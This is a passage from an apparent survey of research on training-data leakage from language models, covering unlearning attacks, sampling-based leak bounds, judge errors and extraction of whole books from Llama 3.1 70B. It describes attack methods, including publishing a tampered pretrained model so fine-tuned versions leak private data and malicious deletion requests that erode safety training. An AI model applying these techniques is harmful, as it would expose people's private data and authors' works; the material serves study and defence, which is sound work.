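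Nobody submitted a real deletion request in this test. Song and colleagues note that little is known about how providers handle such requests, so the threat depends on the assumption that providers will unlearn the text users supply. A provider that instead looks up the person's data in its own training set is much less exposed.

### Pretrained models prepared to leak

Attackers can also use unlearning themselves. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, considered an attacker who alters a pretrained model this way and publishes it for others to download. A victim fine-tunes it on private data and lets people query the fine-tuned model. The attacker has no access to the fine-tuned weights or the victim's data, but must already know part of what that data might contain.

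Training a model on slightly altered copies of a text is a standard way to make it less likely to memorise the exact wording. The attacker does the reverse, making the model unlearn altered copies so that it memorises the original more strongly when the victim later trains on it. The attacker limits the unlearning so that the model still seems to work normally.

The attacker tried to extract 500 texts from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, knowing the first fifth of each. With news summaries, the attacker extracted 177 from the prepared model, compared with 93 from an ordinary one. With personal details such as addresses and passwords, the numbers were 32 and 8. Duplicates in the victim's data made the leak far worse. When each text with personal details appeared 15 times, the attacker extracted 430 of the 500.

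Rashid and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker who has a complete text tries to tell whether the victim trained on it. This can itself be harmful, for instance by revealing that someone is a clinic's patient. For personal details, the best version of the attack identified 61.6% of the texts the victim had used while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Without the prepared model, the better of two standard attacks identified 19.2%.

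Victims can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and by fine-tuning fewer weights. With LoRA, which trains fewer weights, the prepared model leaked 18 news summaries and 5 texts with personal details. In another test, differential privacy with ε = 10 cut extraction from 19 texts to 4, but it also made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 65 to 100. The safest precaution is to download pretrained models only from a trusted source, since the victim has no easy way to detect the change.

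### What a provider can promise, and change

A provider that retrains its model can truthfully tell a person that the current version was not trained on their data, but it can't promise that nobody will extract the data, because that also depends on who has the old version.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues asked whether deletion is in a person's interest if it can expose what they wanted removed. Wu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 on news articles suggest that it usually is. Without deletion, anyone who can query the model and knows half of a passage has a 38.4% chance of getting the rest. After deletion, the chance is 1.3% for people with only the new model and 43.8% for people with both models. Deletion therefore helps unless nearly all likely attackers have kept the old model. The case for deletion is weaker for open weights, and weaker still if comparing the two models reveals whose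 data to look for, as *TRACE* suggests it could.

Providers of production models can make it harder to compare the old and new versions by returning only text, or probabilities for only a few tokens. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that restricting the output weakened their attack without making the model less useful. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, lists postponing the unlearning as another defence, though this leaves the person's data in the live model for longer. Old versions should go offline as soon as the new one is ready, and any copy kept for audits needs to be protected as strictly as the deleted data itself. These measures don't help once people have downloaded the weights, so developers of open-weight models have more reason to remove personal data before training.

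To guard against malicious requests, a provider can check that the text is in its training data and unlearn its own copy instead of the user's wording. Song and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise hidden refusals. It caught every undisguised refusal and between 84.7% and 99.4% of the disguised ones, depending on the surrounding material. At the lowest rate, roughly 78 of about 500 malicious requests would get through, more than the 50 that had been enough for an effective attack. These figures don't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier would reject.

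Even honest requests can damage a model as they accumulate. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that 25 consecutive requests, each handled by gradient ascent, severely reduced what Llama 3 8B knew about the data it was meant to keep. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a provider with requests. Xu, Du and colleagues report that their method, which discards repeated material and updates only the most relevant layers, kept models useful through as many as 300 requests. Discarding material needs care, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" concern different people but look nearly identical to a similarity check.

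Providers can also test a model's refusals after each round of unlearning. A few hundred harmful requests would clearly reveal a jump from 7% to 60%, but GPT-4o's rise to 17% passed OpenAI's checks. Song and colleagues found that harmfulness tended to climb over successive batches of only 30 malicious requests, so providers need to compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous one.

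## Leaks that appear only when a model is asked many times

Tests of refusals and unlearning often record one answer to each question. Because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may receive the same question thousands of times, one answer is a poor guide to whether it will leak harmful information or information it should have forgotten. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn proposed sampling many answers and using statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the model could leak. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

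### Why the most likely answer says little

Testers usually collect one answer to each question using greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. The answer is the same on every run, so results are easy to compare. But most chatbots sample their tokens, so their answers can vary between runs.

Suppose an unlearned model has a 99% probability of starting its reply with "I" and a 1% probability of starting with the name it should have forgotten. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely word, "I", so the tester never sees the name. The test result would be the same if the name had a probability of 40%.

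Sampling one unlikely token can also lead a model to give a whole unlearned answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that once sampling had picked the first token of such an answer, the model became much more confident about the tokens that followed. The probability of the complete answer can then be close to that of its first token. Safety training that mainly affects the opening words of a reply has the same weakness.

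### The chance of at least one leak

Let q be the probability that a single answer leaks. The answer is clean with probability 1 − q, and n independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. So

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63% after 100 answers (1 − 0.99^100) and 95% after 300.

A model that leaks in 1% of its answers will leak once per 100 answers on average, but a leak in any given 100 isn't certain, because some batches contain several and others none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) overlook this in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they treat a model that fails once in a million queries, and receives a million queries a day, as sure to fail every day. About 37% of days would pass without a failure.

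The formula applies to one question at a time. If half the questions leak 2% of the time and the other half never leak, the average rate is 1%. Applying the formula to that average predicts that 100 attempts at each question would expose 63% of the questions, but they would expose only 43%. The cumulative attack success rate avoids this mistake because it is calculated separately for each question.

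### What a clean test leaves open

A tester doesn't know q and has to infer it from a sample. Suppose 100 answers contain no leak. The highest leak rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^100 = 0.05, so q = 2.95%.

A tester who always follows this procedure will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n, so ruling out a leak rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers.

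The first of Scholten and colleagues' four bounds extends this reasoning to samples that contain leaks, using a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. In most experiments, Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers and used 99% confidence. The bound is then 0.45% if no answers leak and about 2% if ten do (about 1% of the sample).

If the true leak rate were at the 0.45% bound, an attacker who drew another 1,000 answers would have about a 99% chance of finding a leak. A test that finds no leaks therefore doesn't rule out near-certain success for an attacker who draws as many answers as the tester did.

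The second bound is for graded scores, where 0 means that an answer reveals nothing and 1 means that it reveals everything. For any level x, it limits the probability that an answer scores above x:

bound = share of sampled answers above x + √[ln(1/α) / 2n],

where α is 1% for 99% confidence. The added term is 4.7 percentage points for 1,024 answers, and halving it takes four times as many. If 20 of the 1,024 answers score above 0.5, the bound is 6.7%. This bound holds for every x at once. A tester who cares about only one level, chosen in advance, can count each answer as a leak or not and use the first bound, which gives about 3.2%.

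The other two bounds limit the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies between answers. A model that reveals a tenth of a secret in every answer and a model that reveals the whole secret in one answer out of ten both have an average of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second. For quick checks during development, Scholten and colleagues add twice the standard deviation to the average. This combined score comes with no guarantee, and it is 0.1 for the first model and 0.7 for the second.

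None of the four bounds assumes anything about how the model's answers are distributed. But each bound covers only one question. If a tester sets separate 99% bounds for 55 questions, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 42%. To get a guarantee for the whole set, the tester needs a higher confidence level for each question.

### Results on unlearned and aligned models

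Scholten and colleagues tested *Who's Harry Potter*, a version of Llama 2 meant to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 answers, a bound that high requires about 80 actual leaks, so a small sample can't explain the result. They also claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the removed information, which goes well beyond this evidence.

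On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, some unlearning methods had identical greedy ROUGE-L scores on a question but very different spreads of scores across 1,024 sampled answers. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, so the greedy test missed only the variation.

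They also sampled replies to 100 harmful requests from three safety-tested models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Greedy decoding consistently underestimated how harmful the replies could be. Angell and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models in 2026, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
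|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled 1,000 times.

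### Training a model to vary less

If rare answers cause the leaks, a developer can try to make the model's answers less varied. Scholten and colleagues do this with entropy, which is high when many tokens are likely and low when one token dominates:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over every token w.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The training looks for

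min L(θ) + a H_forget(θ) − b H_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the loss of an existing unlearning method, and a and b are positive. The second term makes answers about the forget set more predictable, and the third keeps other answers varied. The existing loss is still necessary because a model that always gives the forbidden answer also has low entropy.

The second change Scholten and colleagues make is to set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top token exceeds 90%. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. After entropy training, confidence should exceed 90% mostly on questions about the forget set.

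Adding the two changes to the unlearning method NPO brought the variation in answers about the forget set close to zero. Utility stayed between 0.47 and 0.51, compared with about 0.50 for NPO alone. A provider could use both changes on a production model, but an attacker with an open-weight model can ignore the temperature rule and sample more randomly than the developer intended.

### Leak@k and correct guesses

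Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how quickly leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and average over every possible group of k. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

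1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four answers leaks and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the leak, so the estimate is 0.5.

Researchers sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question from versions of Llama 3.2 1B. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
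|---|---|---|
| Trained on the invented authors | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with the entropy loss | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The entropy loss didn't help in this test. This may be because Scholten and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when they sampled, while this test allowed every token.

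The retrained model is a control that never saw the forgotten authors, so it must have reached 0.622 by guessing. Many of the questions, such as those about an author's genre or parents' occupations, have a limited range of plausible answers, and 128 guesses will often include the right one. In another test, which used news articles, a model retrained without the relevant article was asked for the number of the bus route that would replace route 666. It gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

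The paper presents the rise in leak@k as evidence that unlearned models still hold the information. For NPO, only the difference of 0.123 from the retrained model supports this. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model, so its score of 0.552 isn't evidence of remaining knowledge.

RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own defence. In each round of training, they sample answers from the current model, find the ones that leak and add them to the forget set. On TOFU, this nearly eliminated leaks without reducing the score on the retain set. On the news articles, leak@128 was 0.68, down from 0.94 with NPO, but the retain score also fell, from 0.30 to 0.20.

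A result far below the retrained model's also shows that the unlearning was not exact. A model that knows nothing about an author should sometimes guess correctly, so a model that almost never does has learned to avoid the right answer. An attacker might be able to identify that answer by noting which plausible one never appears, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Estimating risks too rare to observe

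Drawing thousands of answers to every question takes a lot of compute and would probably still miss a leak that occurs once in a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling. They draw answers from a copy of the model altered to comply more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

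In an invented example, the copy gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, while the original gives it once in 100,000. Each time the copy gives the answer, it counts as 0.0001 of a leak, because the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it. If the answer appears in 50 of 500 samples from the copy, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. On real models, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the weights.

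A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small set of requests how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set would be. For each request in the small set, they measured p, the probability that it elicits the unwanted behaviour. They then used a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. Among the riskiest requests, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

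Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The tenth riskiest stands for the top 1 in 100, and the riskiest for the top 1 in 1,000. In this invented case, −ln p is 16 for the tenth riskiest and 8 for the riskiest:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

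No request in the test succeeded in 1,000 tries, but the forecast is that one request in a set of 100,000 will succeed in more than one of every ten tries. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests instead of two, but the forecast is still sensitive to which requests are in the test.

In the main experiment, a model wrote requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that four Claude models from 2024 would give one specific reply to each request. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

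The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, but a developer who sees a low forecast can't tell whether it is one of them.

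A smaller test, closer to real use, sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no request in the small set worked more than half the time, but at least one in the large set did. The forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

### Rewording the question

These results all depend on the tester's prompts and sampling settings. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only fixed inputs, and Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Neither condition holds when an attacker sees a refusal and rewords the request.

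Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The rewordings kept the meaning and weren't designed as attacks, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A tester could have sampled the original request thousands of times and obtained a valid bound well below 1%, but that bound wouldn't have applied to the reworded request.

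Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Forecasting the effect of rewording a new request would be harder, and an attacker who searches for effective wording could find rewordings that do more damage than any in either part.

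Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that when this share was small, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as attempts increased, but it rose sharply when they allowed every token. A provider can therefore reduce leaks by restricting the sampling, if customers can't change the setting.

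### When the judge errs more often than the model leaks

The statistical bounds assume that the tester can recognise every leak. Judge models make mistakes, which matter most when leaks are rare. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking, gives the relationship:

observed rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate),

where α is now the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and β is the share of harmful answers that it misses.

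Suppose a model leaks in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge catches every leak but also flags 1% of the clean answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge flags 100 real leaks and 999 clean answers. The observed rate is 1.1%, 11 times the true rate, and only 9% of the flagged answers are leaks.

Repeated sampling makes this worse. With 100 answers to a question, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5%, but the chance that the judge flags at least one answer is 67%. It would be 63% even if the model never leaked. More samples tighten the statistical bound, but that bound applies to how often the judge flags an answer, not how often the model leaks.

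These errors could affect the 74% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests through errors alone. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo 3, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests, but judges can be much less accurate on some models than on others. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), people who checked another automatic judge found a false-positive rate of 1% for GPT-4o, but 43% and 38% for two models hardened against attack.

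*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked the judge that Angell and colleagues used, mostly on answers produced under attack. The judge had flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but its distribution of scores supports this reading.) People also counted factually wrong attempts to comply as harmful, so even fewer answers would have helped an attacker. The study found that attacks with many attempts benefit most from the judge's errors, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag an answer as harmful.

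A tester can measure the judge's errors and correct for them, but the correction is unreliable at low leak rates. The judge in *ATTCK-R* wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless answers, or 9.6%, and missed 14.8% of the harmful ones. If it flagged 10% of a model's answers, the corrected leak rate would be about 0.6%. But 157 answers are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The corrected leak rate would be about 6% if the false-positive rate were 5%, and negative if it were 15%.

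Having people check the flagged answers is more reliable. In the example with 100,000 answers, they would read only 1,099. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies reported success rates by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. That share varies with the model and the attack, so testers need new human checks for each combination. Checking flagged answers also can't find the leaks that the judge missed. With a miss rate of 14.8%, about 15 of the 100 real leaks would remain uncounted.

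## Whole books in the weights of Llama 3.1 70B

A tester who knows which text might leak and can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a leak directly, without drawing thousands of answers or relying on a judge. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models, all released before 2025, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers got it to write out the whole Harry Potter book from the first few words.

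### From web searches to exact probabilities

A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so extraction reveals only part of what it has memorised.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors had a language model generate a large amount of text, picked out the samples that looked memorised and searched for them on the web, as a proxy for the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the amount of memorised text such attacks find as a loose lower bound on the total.

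By 2023, Carlini and another group had developed a more systematic test. The tester takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50 (the suffix). The test uses greedy decoding, so the result for each passage is either yes or no.

That test can miss text that a model would often produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023. The model's top choice was correct for each of the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct 37th token was its second choice. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text, so the passage counted as not memorised. With ordinary random sampling, the model would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

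Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes or no with a probability. For a 50-token suffix, it is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given the prefix and the correct tokens so far. One pass through the model gives all 50 factors, so the tester doesn't have to generate anything.

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the probability of the whole suffix. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it takes 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.99 per token, the suffix has a probability of about 61%, and four attempts are enough.

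### 200 books, tested every ten characters

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to the whole of each book. They took a passage of 100 tokens, moved ten characters forward and took another, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. For a 50-token suffix to reach that threshold, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

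The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that Meta, among others, used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The models they tested included several generations of Llama, the Pythia models, and others whose developers hadn't said whether they used Books3. The team ran over 3,000 experiments.

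For each book, the paper reports coverage, the share of the text, measured in characters, that falls within at least one extracted suffix. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for the Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued.

| Model | Book | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
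| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter book was about 96%. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* popularized a figure of 42%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and is close to the 43.3% in the table. The 96% and 42% figures are both correct, but a coverage figure means little without its threshold. Coverage also takes the best result for each character from roughly 20 overlapping suffixes, so it doesn't mean that anyone could extract that share of the book in one piece.

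### A low average and a complete book

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but the amount varied widely between books. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, while a few were almost completely memorised. Companies defending copyright cases have used low averages like the 0.6% figure to call memorisation a rare bug, but an average doesn't show how memorisation is distributed. A model would average 0.6% across 1,000 equally long books if it had memorised six completely and nothing of the others, or if it had memorised 0.6% of each. Only the first case would be a serious problem for six particular authors, and the results for Llama 3.1 70B are closer to that case.

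Models of similar size also memorised very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Among Llama models of about the same size, newer versions usually memorised more.

Nobody outside Meta knows why Llama 3.1 70B memorised whole books. Researchers quoted by 404 Media suspect that choices made in training, such as leaving duplicates in the data, are responsible. They also note that the books it memorised best are popular online.

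### Writing out the book

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce a long text, because each test prompts it with 50 correct tokens and covers only the next 50. To reproduce a long text, the model has to continue from its own output, and one mistake could make the rest diverge from the original.

Cooper and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B and the Harry Potter book. They gave the model a few words from the opening line and had it generate a short stretch at a time. They added each stretch to the prompt and dropped the oldest part, so the model was soon continuing only its own output. They generated the text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This helps when the right token is briefly the second choice, as in the Pythia example. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers' program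 had to prompt it to start the next chapter.

The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a measure of word-by-word similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and spelling ("Mom" for "Mum"), though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same set-up produces the same text every time.

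The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. But it rules out the explanation that the high coverage comes from the model knowing only disconnected fragments.

Memorisation may also matter in court. If a model contains most of a book, a court could decide that the model is itself a copy, and that everyone who downloads it receives one. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, though nobody can recall downloaded weights. In the two American decisions that the paper discusses, the courts weren't receptive to the argument that a model is a derivative of the books it was trained on. Uneven memorisation could also hurt authors who sue as a group, since a model may have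 memorised one author's book and nothing of another's.

### The tester already has the book

One objection is that a tester needs the book to run the test. Someone trying to steal a book this way would need half of it for the prefixes, might have to make 1,000 attempts at each suffix, and couldn't tell which of the answers was right. Cooper and colleagues agree that nobody would do this, and add that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

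The objection is fair if someone presents coverage as a measure of how easily a book can be stolen. But testing whether the weights contain a book requires the original text for comparison. For the Harry Potter book, the objection is wrong even about theft, because the researchers supplied only a few words. Private data is also different. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone who is after a phone number or a credit card number can often check a guess by other means.

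Supplying text would be a flaw if the prompt gave away the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, where they gave a chat model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, passages and told it to repeat them. The model repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had never seen equally well. Its success on the training passages was therefore not evidence of memorisation, which would have been hard to notice without testing the unseen ones.

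### Ruling out a good guess

A capable model can also finish a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable. To find out how often this happened, the 2025 study ran its test on text that the model should not have been able to memorise.

One control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. On Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it produced suffixes above the threshold in only four small places. These contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere. A second control used books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Lucky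 guesses therefore can't account for the results on *Harry Potter*.

Guessing is a much bigger problem for short passages. In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles it had trained on and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be guesses. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the newer ones, which contained text from the training data.

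They turned this comparison into a formal test. The tester scores the passage in question and N comparable passages that the model can't have seen, then calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

Suppose four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage being tested. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who claims memorisation only when p is at most 1% will be wrong about no more than 1% of unseen passages. This guarantee holds only if the unseen passages are comparable to the one being tested. It also applies to each claim separately, so a tester who checks thousands of passages should still expect some false alarms.

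### A dispute over five-word matches

A current disagreement centres on these controls. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on novels, then gave them plot summaries of passages from other books and asked them to write the passages. The paper reports that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure isn't valid evidence of memorisation. The measure counts any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools 100 answers for every excerpt and counts a match with any part of the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 answers, or about 100 times as much text as the book. The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and often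 reuse their wording. The study removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but a detailed summary can steer a model towards the original phrasing without sharing five words in a row with it.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. He also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of undiscovered memorisation. But the study has no control to show how much of the 85–90% is coincidence, so neither side knows the true figure. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models were trained would help settle this. Cooper made his criticism public partly because people considering lawsuits had asked him about using the paper as evidence.

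### Text that the tests miss

The 50-token test with a 0.1% threshold avoids false alarms but misses a lot of memorized text. Lengthening the prefixes alone, from 50 tokens to 800, raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Coverage of the 2025 novel in the same comparison stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice, so the extra context wasn't simply making every text easier to guess.

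Insisting on an exact match hides more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, added up the probabilities of continuations that differed from the original by up to five token edits. There are far too many to check one by one, so they used a form of beam search to find the most probable, which gives a lower bound. For OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the share that counted as extracted depended heavily on the test:

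| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates for articles written after the model's training stayed near zero. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 1,606 passages for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of them, the chance of an exact match was zero, because the sampling method considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and a required token wasn't among them. Often the difference was as small as a space beside a dash.

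The 0.1% threshold also misses memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* paired four older books with newer ones by the same authors, and set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in the newer book. These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below 0.1%. By this measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

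One newer book is weak evidence for setting a threshold, because another might contain a more predictable sentence. The team also had to remove passages that quoted older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". But with thresholds 100,000 times higher, the three figures were still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%, so they don't depend on the exact threshold.

Nobody could extract most of this text by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing a suffix whose probability is 10⁻²¹, someone making 1,000 attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, someone could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with small differences. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could obtain it within a stated budget.

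A passage that fails all these tests may still be in the weights. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that existing extraction methods leave around 90% of partly memorised training data unexplored. A developer can use a failed extraction to argue that the risk is low, but not that the weights no longer contain the text.

### What prevention costs

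Removing duplicates before training is the cheapest measure. In 2022, Katherine Lee and co-authors reported that models trained on text without duplicates reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Those models were small by today's standards, but Rashid and colleagues later found that repetition also made extraction far easier in Llama 2 7B. Hayes and colleagues found that the yes-or-no test underestimates the true extraction rate by more as repetitions increase, so developers who rely on it will underestimate the effect of duplicates.

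Deduplication can leave many copies of famous passages in the training data. The seven largest models in the 2025 study had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Software that removes repeated documents will keep two different web pages that share a quotation, and software that removes repeated passages can miss copies with small changes.

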